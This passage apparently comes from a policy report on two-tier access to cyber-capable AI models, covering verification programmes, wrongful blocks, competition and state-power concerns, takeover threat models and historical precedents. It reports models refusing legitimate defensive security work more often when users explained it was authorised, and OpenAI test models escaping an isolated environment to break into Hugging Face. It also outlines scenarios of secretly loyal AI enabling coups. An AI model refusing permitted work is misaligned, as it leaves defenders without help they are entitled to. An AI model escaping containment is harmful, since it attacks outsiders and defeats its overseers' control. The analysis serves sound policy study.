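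Explaining that the work was authorised made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, against 11.6% of the others. Harder tasks could account for some of the gap, so Campbell and colleagues resubmitted the same requests without the explanations, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat that claim as a sign of misuse.

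The models were from 2024, and a program identified refusals by looking for typical phrases, so the percentages may not apply to current products. The study also measured refusals by the models themselves, while much of the blocking in 2026 comes from separate classifiers, which have a similar problem. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested various add-on defences on harmless requests that weren't specifically about security. When used with Google's Gemma model, one defence fully refused more than half of a set of ambiguous but safe requests. The defence that refused least was also worse at stopping harmful requests.

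Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, was attacked in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff sent the attacker's commands and code to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in showing that open models are useful. Fortune (2026) noted that the company's account came as some investors and policy analysts were already complaining that too much emphasis on safety was slowing American AI companies. But the failure is easy to believe, because anyone investigating an attack has to show the model what the attacker did. Although Anthropic lists incident response and reverse-engineering malware as benign, it warned in October that its classifiers might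 interrupt malware analysis by users without special approval.

Approval could have spared the responders this trouble only if they already had it, because a team under attack can't wait days for a decision. In July, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications to its verification scheme within two business days, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

### Why most blocked requests are honest

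Even an accurate filter blocks mostly honest people if attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose a public model receives a million security requests in a week, 1,000 of them from attackers, and the filter blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the honest ones. It would block 990 requests from attackers and 19,980 from honest people.

| Filter | Attackers' requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of all blocks |
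|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2% | 990 of 1,000 | 19,980 of 999,000 | 95% |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 10% | 999 of 1,000 | 99,900 of 999,000 | 99% |

The first filter classifies 98% of requests correctly, yet it blocks about 20 honest requests for every attacker's request it blocks. The second, which has a wider safety margin, blocks nine more of the attackers' requests and 79,920 more honest ones, or 8,880 for each additional attacker's request.

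The public might still accept thousands of wrongful blocks to prevent one serious attack if each block only meant a slightly worse answer from Opus. But a block does far more harm if it leaves a hospital's security team without help during a break-in.

Wrongful blocks also affect some people much more than others. A technician who sends 50 security requests in a day has about a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block under the first filter if its mistakes are random, which they probably aren't. In the student competition, someone securing a server would have met constant refusals, while someone reading logs would have met none.

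Verification can reduce these errors. Very few of the people a developer has checked should be attackers, so the developer can loosen the filter for them. But if 900,000 of the honest requests move to a verified tier, attackers' share of the remaining security requests rises from 0.1% to 1%. The developer then has more reason to be strict with everyone who isn't verified, including honest people who couldn't get approval.

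Better filters can help everyone, as Anthropic showed with its biology safeguards in August. Anthropic says it has also begun to consider how trustworthy an account appears when screening requests to its newest Opus models.

### Applying for verified access

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has combined two older schemes since 6 October. One was Project Glasswing, and the other gave security teams looser safeguards on Opus and the smaller Sonnet models. OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak, at first relied on automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

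The companies' current rules compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access: incident response, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws; includes Mythos 5.2 | Daybreak Blue: similar work with fewer refusals, but only on some general models |
| Offensive testing | Red Team Access: exploit development and authorised break-in tests, for up to 75 users | Daybreak Red: similar work with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber; GPT‑6 Cyber needs separate approval |
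| Critical systems | Specialized Access: tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users | No separate tier |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, from age 18 |
| After a rejection | Apply again after seven days | Try again if the system offers another attempt |

The booking firm would apply for Defense Access, giving its legal name, address and registration number, describing its security work and confirming that it meets the security requirements. The person applying may also have to show a photo ID. Approval doesn't necessarily cover the whole company. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September letter to the company Fintable, lifted the default blocks for one account and said any others would need their own applications.

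The two lowest tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. An individual with Defense Access can use Anthropic's strongest model. Daybreak Blue does less than it did in August, because OpenAI has kept the standard safeguards on its newest models for Blue users. They get fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, but not on GPT‑6.2 Sol or any version of Astra. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra.

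Neither scheme gives people much chance to appeal a decision. In July Anthropic admitted that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and it provided an appeal form. It now tells rejected applicants to reapply, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Approved users can report a wrongful block to either company, but the response may come too late to help.

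OpenAI has made at least one mistake that affected people it had already approved. After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, it removed access from some individual Blue users. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

### What approval costs

Users must meet strict security requirements, because a verified account is valuable to a thief. From 15 December, Anthropic will require even Defense Access users to log in with a method that resists phishing, and will stop accepting long-lived keys for connecting their software to the model. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, it also checks their government ID and signals such as the health of their device. Someone who loses every login method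 and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

Anthropic's Red Team Access also requires background checks, limits on outgoing network traffic, and devices that the organisation controls. A bank probably has all of these already, while a firm with three programmers may have none.

Anthropic's data retention could also be a problem for the booking firm, since the firm's logs may contain patients' details that it has promised not to share. OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't change a customer's existing retention settings.

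The contract can also carry a financial risk. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, if a customer's approved access is used in breach of the rules, the customer must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, without the usual limits on its liability. A large company can insure itself or negotiate, but a small one could face a bill it can't pay.

Some applicants can't qualify no matter how much they pay. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers a country's laws and whether anyone could force an approved organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules may keep the model from a hostile state, but they also exclude honest defenders who work there.

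The price of the models themselves has become a much smaller obstacle. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, it fell from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $10 and $50 for Mythos 5, the same as for the public Fable 5. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, which is 68% less than Mythos Preview. A scan of the booking system that used 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would have cost $1,500 with Mythos Preview and would cost $480 with Mythos 5.2.

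A volunteer might still find $480 too much for one scan. Anthropic's Pro plan doesn't include Mythos in its normal allowance, so users have to buy extra credits to use it. The developers' free scans and credits help some of these people. For a business, the staff time needed to meet the security requirements and deal with the findings may well cost more than the scan.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

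These controls didn't exist in their present form when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got in through an outside contractor's systems on the day of the announcement. About two weeks later the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

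No known attack resulted, but the restriction had failed to keep Mythos Preview from people who ignored the rules. It had also wrongly shut out the booking firm's technician, who would have followed the rules.

The filters on public models also let through some requests they should block. Amazon researchers found the jailbreak behind the June dispute, and in one case it led Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5, so this failure gave attackers very little. The new classifier blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

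An identity check can't prevent every misuse, since an approved employee can turn dishonest. But it gives the developer a name to connect with suspicious activity, which is one reason Anthropic wants to retain the data. A thief who takes over an approved account bypasses the check.

### People with no one to vouch for them

A developer can check a company's registration number, certificates and clients, but a hobbyist may have only a passport and an explanation of what they are trying to do. Anthropic accepts individuals on that basis, which makes its lowest tier much more open than Glasswing was. But neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit development, so an independent researcher who finds a flaw may be unable to get a model's help in proving how serious it is.

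Students are at a particular disadvantage because they have had little time to build a reputation. Daybreak also excludes anyone under 18. Claims Journal said Defense Access was for researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's current instructions don't mention such a record for individuals. If reviewers do expect one, beginners will have to report vulnerabilities before they can use the best tool for finding them.

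Anthropic lets individuals look for flaws on their own behalf and claim rewards for them, but work for a client needs a separate approval, which is open only to organisations already in the programme. A clinic that hires a freelance consultant therefore may not benefit from the consultant's access. Starting a company doesn't solve this immediately, because a small testing firm with no accreditation or recent credit for a published flaw must be at least a year old and employ at least two certified testers to get Red Team Access.

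Having a reputable employer may not help someone who wants access for their own projects. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company said they had applied for access for personal research. Anthropic had approved them instantly, but OpenAI rejected them even though the identity check had succeeded, and support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't disclose.

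Developers have some reason to be cautious about individuals. A criminal can more easily invent a hobby than a company with a public record, and anyone OpenAI or Anthropic removes could try to return under another person's name. But the public also loses something when independent researchers are excluded. In the months after Glasswing began, people with no stated employer found about as many of the partners' published flaws as the partners' own staff did.

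## Does unequal access give governments and companies too much power over the public?

Approved users can misuse a powerful model or profit from being among the few who have it, although the case for restricting models treats them as protection against criminals. Critics argue that early access distorts competition between companies and gives governments too much power over citizens. They also argue that restricting public access does nothing about accidents and misuse inside the organisations that keep access. Little evidence of deliberate abuse has emerged so far, but serious accidents have happened inside such organisations.

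### An advantage over rivals

Suppose two security firms bid to protect a chain of clinics. One has access to Mythos and presents a list of flaws in the clinics' software. The other has more experienced staff but no comparable list, so it will probably lose the contract.

This is why Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI kingmakers in June. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios added that selective access let both developers make money from their most dangerous capabilities while they were considering stock market listings. Anthropic also sells code scanning directly to businesses, so it competes with some of the firms whose access it controls.

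The advantage may not last. Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, called Anthropic the most important partner for every security company, but only until the next capable model came out. It also expected customers to stop paying much for finding flaws, which a model can do cheaply, and to pay instead for advice on which flaws matter and how to fix them. Since October, smaller firms have been able to apply for Mythos themselves. But if the clinics signed a three-year contract in June, the losing firm's access in October comes too late to win them back.

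Nobody has published figures on how many customers the chosen firms gained this way. Their products probably became safer, which was the purpose of the programme and is good for their customers.

### What competition law can do

In the spring, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, that Project Glasswing might break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Singh thought a court might see the project as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, since Google could secure its products while smaller competitors waited. She also pointed out that exchanging information can be illegal even if the companies never fix a price.

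The claim about a joint refusal looks weak. American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, and Anthropic says it chose the partners itself. No public evidence shows that Google or Microsoft asked it to leave anyone out.

Singh's worry about information is better supported. Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the partners had asked for the programme's confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later relaxed the rules so that partners could share findings and best practices with other companies, regulators and the public. That removes much of the problem if the partners do share them.

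Competition authorities haven't taken a clear position. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official wanted to hear more about collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem. The authorities have been busier with other parts of the industry. According to Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026), the US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, and the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm. None of the cases Bologa describes concerns access to a restricted model.

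Excluded firms could also turn to European law, which can force a dominant company to deal with its rivals. *Reaching tipping point*, by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that the European Commission has provisionally found that Meta abused its position by refusing rival AI assistants access to WhatsApp. But Meta had dominated its market for years and had previously let other companies use the service, whereas Anthropic faces strong competitors and never opened Mythos to everyone. In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, Zapata Sevilla finds the legal standard for such cases uncertain and argues that a strict test should be met before a developer is ordered to share its model. A small security firm would therefore struggle to win access to Mythos in court.

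Competition has worked faster than the law. In May, OpenAI offered the EU access to its new cyber model while Anthropic was still in talks with the EU, according to a headline from the competition news service CPI (2026).

### A state with better tools than its citizens

Governments protect people, but they also spy on them and hack them. If a security agency uses a restricted model to find a flaw in a messaging app that journalists rely on, it can report the flaw, or keep it secret and use it to read the journalists' messages. A technician at their newspaper, working with a weaker model, may never find the flaw.

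Project Glasswing still gives the journalists some protection, because an installed patch keeps out governments as well as criminals. The journalists are in more danger if the app comes from a small team that had no access to Mythos.

Surveillance often doesn't depend on secret flaws, though. An agency that already holds phone records and camera footage mainly needs a capable general model to sort through them. Journalists can buy nearly the same general ability by subscribing to Fable, but even access to Mythos wouldn't give them the agency's records.

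A developer that controls access can also protect citizens from their government. According to RUSI, Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic could refuse these uses because the department needed its permission, whereas a government can download and use an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

### Rewarding allies

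Officials who control access have power over companies even if they never use the model themselves. Just Security compares the June executive order to other policies in which the Trump administration controlled something people needed and could use it to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners keep their privileged access, so such a reward could last indefinitely.

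RUSI adds that early access can help AI developers win government contracts, so developers have a reason to stay on good terms with officials. It worries more about governments taking control of what developers offer. The industry has no common standard for access, so each developer negotiates alone. A developer that the government has just labelled a security risk would find it hard to refuse a request.

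The Stimson Center warned that officials could use reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to reduce danger. The best evidence is that the June ban on Fable and Mythos followed a public fight between the government and Anthropic. But Amazon had also told officials about a real jailbreak, so this evidence is circumstantial. There is no public record of officials keeping an organisation off a partner list for political reasons, but outsiders would find it hard to notice if they had, because the criteria and most of the names are secret.

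Companies have also used their control in ways the public couldn't see. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic switched users to a weaker model if it suspected them of trying to copy Fable 5. It didn't tell them about the switch, so they could get worse answers without knowing why. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible on 11 June, two days after the launch. Stimson thinks a less scrupulous company could use the same methods to control what answers people get.

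In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie object to a private company deciding which infrastructure to defend first. If Anthropic overlooks a flaw in a hospital's software, patients who had no say in the decision suffer the consequences. Schneier and Lie ask for independent audits, published performance figures, and funding to give academics and civil-society researchers access, though they don't necessarily want Mythos released to everyone.

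### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Anyone planning a coup today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate. Any of them can refuse or warn others, which protects even countries whose leaders would like to hold on to power illegally.

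Advanced AI could remove that protection. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, and the army might then install it without knowing about that loyalty. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons development.

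Exclusive access matters because the people who might stop a coup would have no comparable AI. A parliament's security staff couldn't find the flaws that the plotters were using to read its messages. Independent experts couldn't check the army's new software for hidden loyalties as well as its makers could conceal them. The plotters could use each gain to prepare the next, until it was too late for anyone to resist.

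A group could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one without planning a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company or country might buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, file huge numbers of patents, or shape regulation in its favour.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes barring the US government from using AI for certain purposes until Congress has passed a law approving the particular system.

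A coup of this kind isn't possible yet, because armies and ministries still depend on people. Two-tier access doesn't necessarily make one more likely. If parliaments, courts, rival companies and independent researchers all have the restricted model, nobody has exclusive access to it, even though the public can't use it. The greater danger is a model that only its developer or one government can use. The June order deliberately creates a short period like this by letting the government use a new model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner can.

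### Risky use behind closed doors

Limits on public access to a model don't apply to the developer's own staff. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) says safeguards must also cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors".

According to OpenAI, two of its models escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems without the company intending it. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

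Restricting public access could not have prevented OpenAI's accidental cyberattack on Hugging Face because, as MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, the harm happened before any outsider had access to the research model. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considers the attack the strongest case yet that unequal access to models damages security. OpenAI had switched off safeguards on the attacking models, while the safeguards on commercial models led Hugging Face's staff to use a Chinese model to analyse the attack.

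LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* names two other cases that came to light later, one in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software components, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in their experiments, though that number doesn't show how many harmed anyone. These were accidents, not attempts to gain power, but if a company can't prevent its models from attacking outsiders by accident, outsiders have reason to doubt that it would notice an employee using them to attack on purpose.

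The law only partly covers developers' internal use of AI models. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that some rules governments passed or proposed in 2025 applied only to models released outside the company, while others exempted research without clearly distinguishing it from ordinary internal use. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* describes three sets of rules that require the leading developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use. But the developers write the reports themselves, and LawAI warns that limits on the EU's duty to report incidents could leave some incidents undisclosed. Before the October brief, Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) had called for an investigation into what went wrong.

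### Replies to the critics

Supporters of restriction have four main replies, which work better against some of these arguments than others.

| Reply | Commercial advantage | Political power | Risky internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability in everyone's hands also threatens the public | Justifies a delay, but not favouring particular firms | Justifies limits, but not secret criteria | Doesn't address it |
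| A few users are easier to audit than millions | Does little for excluded rivals | Works if the auditor is independent of the government | Works if someone actually monitors the staff |
| Wide access to models doesn't equalise computing power or data | Partly answers it | Answers much of the case for public release | Doesn't address it |
| Competition limits each developer | The best answer | Limits companies more than governments | Can make the problem worse |

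When powerful people look untrustworthy, it is easy to underestimate the danger of giving everyone access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that one person could cause a catastrophe by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. If one user in a million would do so, a restricted program with 2,000 users would probably include no such person, while a public model with 100 million users would have about 100. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous models from the general public, but someone would still have to decide which 2,000 users to trust.

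A small group is easier to audit, but that helps only if someone audits it. MacCarthy and Beier say that OpenAI did not monitor the models during its July tests, even though its own researchers were in charge. Governments are even harder to audit, because a spy agency can classify its records and a watchdog may not know which model the agency uses.

Equal access to models would leave other inequalities in place. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with enough computing power can do the research needed to hold AI companies to account. If each scan cost $480, the earlier estimate for the clinic's booking system, a charity with $10,000 could afford 20 scans, while an agency with $100 million could afford more than 200,000. But if the charity only wants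 to protect the few programs it uses, 20 scans might be enough, so access would still be worth having.

Competition does most to limit any one developer's commercial power, as OpenAI's offer to the EU suggests. Foreign competitors also make it harder for a government to control who has capable AI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) noted that China's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT‑5.6 on at least one benchmark as the White House was tightening its control over American models. But an American company that depends on government contracts can't escape official pressure by pointing to a Chinese rival.

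Competition can make AI development inside the companies more dangerous. MacCarthy and Beier explain that a developer that slows down to make its experiments safer risks falling permanently behind those that don't. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption so they can slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their lead. An exemption could make internal testing safer, but it would also let the companies that control access to the strongest models agree on how quickly everyone else gets better ones.

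## What terms of access would protect the public better?

Exclusive access would do less harm if it had an end date, if applicants knew the rules and could challenge a refusal, and if an outsider checked the developer's decisions. But an organisation with no time to use a model needs someone else to find and fix the flaws in its systems, whatever the terms of access. Governments and security researchers have made similar choices about encryption, satellite navigation and software flaws.

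### Weak encryption for export

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Software sold abroad had to use keys short enough for American intelligence agencies to break. For RSA, a common method of setting up a secure connection, the limit was 512 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a strong edition to Americans and a weak one to everyone else. The government lifted most of these limits in 2000, but many web servers kept the weak option so that old browsers could still connect.

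In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit the export-grade encryption that remained. Both let an attacker positioned between a browser and a website alter the opening messages so that the site uses an export-grade key, even though both sides support stronger ones. In the FREAK attack, announced in March, a bug made the browser accept a weak RSA key, which an attacker could break with about $100 of rented computing. University of Michigan researchers found that about 37% of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable. Logjam, announced in May, used a flaw in the connection standard itself and affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites.

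The rule was supposed to weaken only foreigners' security, but by 2015 it had exposed Americans too. It included no plan for removing the weak option from products once the rule ended.

Export-grade encryption was a defect inside the product that an attacker could switch on, whereas a public AI model with safeguards doesn't add a vulnerability to anyone's browser. Encryption is also almost entirely protective, while a model that finds flaws helps attackers too, so the case for restricting the model is stronger. A similar problem could still arise in scanning software. If a program starts skipping files that a model refuses to read, and the model's developer later loosens the safeguards, the program's users will keep the old restriction without knowing it.

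### Blurred satellite signals

Until May 2000 the US government deliberately added errors to the GPS signal that civilians used, so that enemies couldn't aim weapons with it. The American military had a separate, accurate signal. A civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. After President Clinton ordered the added errors switched off, a civilian receiver was typically wrong by 20 metres or less.

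Clinton gave two main reasons for ending the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal. Accurate positions were very valuable to civilians, from emergency services to shipping, and the military had shown that it could block the civilian signal in one region during a conflict without degrading it for the whole world. The errors also no longer achieved much, because the US Coast Guard was already broadcasting corrections that removed most of them.

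In 1996 the government promised to end the practice within ten years and to review it annually from 2000. It stopped at the first opportunity. The deadline gave officials a reason to develop the regional alternative in the meantime.

The comparison fails because no one has as much control over AI. One government owned all the satellites and could have turned the errors back on the next day. An AI developer has that kind of control over a model on its own computers, where it can close accounts, but not over a rival's model or published weights. The military also had a working alternative to the errors. No one has an equally reliable way to let a hospital's technician use a hacking model while blocking criminals from using it.

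### Ninety days, then publication

Coordinated disclosure is the closest of these precedents, because everyone expects the secrecy to end. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for making it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker does so in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so that people can install the patch. Researchers adopted deadlines because some makers would otherwise leave flaws unfixed for years. However, when a maker is slow, the flaw sometimes becomes public before its customers have a patch.

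A disclosure deadline works well for a single flaw because one maker can repair it, and publishing the flaw does little harm once people have the repair. No single patch makes releasing a model safe, because the model finds flaws in thousands of makers' software and will find new ones next year.

Fixing even two flaws can take most of 90 days. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to fix two flaws in PHP, the open-source language behind many websites. The security firm Calif had found one of them with GPT‑5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found both independently. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the announcement.

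*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI developed from this experience. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use frontier models to look for ways around the fix. Organisations that need time to prepare are then told about the flaw, followed by governments, and then by a wider group of software distributors and operators. After the patch ships, everyone gets guidance. OpenAI did not set the length of these stages and asked maintainers how long they should be. A team would reconsider its timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, or the repair stalled.

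### An end date for exclusive access

The Stimson Center and OpenAI have both said that narrow access shouldn't become routine, which leaves open how long it should last. A developer could announce on the first day that the chosen defenders' exclusive access will end on a set date, or earlier if a comparable open-weight model appears.

Existing estimates suggest restricting access for about 20 weeks. With Mythos Preview, an average patch takes about 19 weeks to reach users, by Landolt and colleagues' estimates, so a much shorter restriction would end before then. Open-weight models have been four to seven months behind on hacking, so a much longer restriction would leave the remaining defenders without a tool that attackers could download. For GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, 20 weeks end on 21 January 2027, near the start of the period in which an open-weight model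 would match it if the past lag holds.

The developer could end exclusive access without giving everyone full access. It could admit every defender who passes an identity check. It could also lift the safeguards on an older model while keeping them on the newest, which avoids having to distinguish requests for easy exploits from requests for hard ones when the two can look the same. A technician whose request Fable blocks would then get an answer from the older model, which would be no more dangerous than the models attackers can already download.

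This would give the public less protection against small-time criminals, because using a hosted model takes only an account, while running GLM-5.3 takes expensive chips and some skill. The chosen companies would also lose an advantage over their competitors, and they would probably argue that the flaws they have found aren't fixed yet. In November, 4,458 flaws reported to open-source maintainers alone were still unfixed. If unfixed flaws justify an extension, exclusive access may never end.

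An end date on exclusive access limits how far everyone else falls behind, but it doesn't close the gap if a new model comes out before the last one's exclusive period ends. If a developer releases a model every three months and keeps each one exclusive for five, the chosen defenders will always be one or two models ahead.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) complained that nobody knew what developers had to do to get a new model approved for release, including the US administration that was approving them. Organisations seeking permission to use a model have had much the same trouble with government lists, and with Glasswing before October.

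OpenAI's plan for disclosing software flaws shows that a developer can publish its criteria for sharing information. According to Zorz, the company weighs how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret. Comparable organisations are meant to get the same treatment, and the software's maintainers, not OpenAI, make the final decision. If the same criteria governed access to models, they would favour a small firm whose software runs in 300 hospitals over a large retailer that protects only itself.

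A developer should tell rejected applicants why it refused them, because they can't correct an error they don't know about. Banks in the United States already do this on a large scale. A lender that refuses someone credit generally has to respond within 30 days and either give the main reasons or explain how to get them. A developer could choose from a short list of reasons: identity not confirmed, security requirements not met, no evidence of defensive work, or a suspicion it can't discuss. Someone who hadn't made the original decision would hear any appeal.

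The developer would have to pay for more reviewers. Detailed reasons would also help criminals improve their next application, and the last item on that list could become an excuse for never explaining anything. Public criteria can still be unfair. A rule that requires two certified testers and a year of trading is clear, but it keeps out a new firm with one excellent programmer.

How long an appeal takes may matter more than any of this. Thirty days to decide an appeal would be reasonable for a loan, but it is about a fifth of a 20-week head start. An appeal over access to a new model is useful only if someone decides it within a few days.

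### Someone to check the gatekeepers

Schneier and Lie wanted an independent auditor to review Anthropic's choices. That auditor could also examine wrongful blocks and rejected applications. It could publish the totals without naming any organisation, so the partners wouldn't become better-known targets.

Such an audit needn't be large. If an auditor rechecks 300 randomly chosen rejected applications and decides that 30 deserved approval, the true error rate is probably between about 7% and 13%. A developer or Congress could tell from that whether many honest defenders were losing access.

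Most current proposals for oversight cover the models rather than decisions about who can use them. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the Trump administration in October for federal safety standards and independent testing. OpenAI also supports independent assessments. Such assessments could show whether a model is dangerous, but not whether a hospital's security supplier got a fair decision on its application for access.

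A suitable auditor is hard to find. An auditor paid by the developer may go easy on it to keep the contract. A government agency has the expertise, but the government also chooses trusted partners and may use the models to spy. It could silence its own auditor, as it did when officials told CAISI to stop reporting test results. An auditor that reported to a legislature or a court would be more independent, but it would need security clearance and technical staff that these bodies seldom have.

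According to a commentary in CyberScoop, governments should lead much of this work. AI companies have some reason to help defenders, because they want good publicity and secure software for themselves. But they also want to limit their liability, and nobody elected them to protect the country.

### Release to everyone, with monitoring

Saxe would drop most of the vetting and rely on monitoring to catch abuse. Under that policy, the responders at Hugging Face would have got their answers immediately, and so would small firms that don't know to apply for access.

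The proposal changes what happens when a filter is wrong. In the earlier invented example, a filter flagged 20,970 requests in a week, of which 19,980 were honest. Under two-tier access, everyone flagged gets a refusal or a weaker answer. Under monitoring, they get their answer and someone reviews the request afterwards. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 1,750 hours a week, which is work for 44 full-time reviewers. A company of this size can afford that. Customers would lose some privacy, since strangers would read some of their code.

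To prevent an attack, however, monitoring has to be faster than the attack. In its quickest run, GPT‑6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network in a little over five hours. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning can help the victim and the police, but can't prevent the break-in. The provider would again need a safeguard classifier to interrupt suspicious work as it happens, and it would make the same errors. A gang could also spread an attack over many accounts so that none looked alarming.

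Saxe answers that serious attackers will avoid a service that monitors them. That's plausible if they can get the same capability elsewhere, but much less so otherwise. His proposal therefore suits what Mythos Preview could do in April, which anyone has been able to do roughly as well with a downloadable model since August. Applying it to Astra's ability to take over a hardened network would be much riskier. The provider also couldn't undo a mistake by closing accounts, because people could keep any exploits they had already obtained.

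### The result without the tool

Someone who runs a hospital doesn't especially want a hacking model. They want to know what is wrong with their systems and to have it fixed. A developer or a government could run the model itself and hand over only the findings. The 2025 report that introduced differential access includes this among four example schemes:

| Scheme | Who gets what | Main weakness |
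|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Many start-ups and established suppliers get early access and help to build products for sectors such as energy | Products take a long time to reach operators |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Independent researchers and academics who pass identity checks can request exploits that the model refuses to write for others | Someone may steal an approved account or pose as a researcher |
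| Rapid response force | A small group of major software and security companies uses the model to find flaws and speed up patching | Benefits large companies most |
| Testing as a service | A government or developer keeps the model and uses it to test other organisations' defences | The tester sees everyone's weaknesses |

The rapid response force largely became Project Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the report, noted in the national security publication Lawfare that the report had suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as members, and all three joined Glasswing a year later. The scheme for researchers resembles the verification programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI now run, but it would let individuals request exploits. The report also proposed legal protection for developers who gave researchers such access under agreed safeguards, because developers who fear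 being sued will prefer to refuse.

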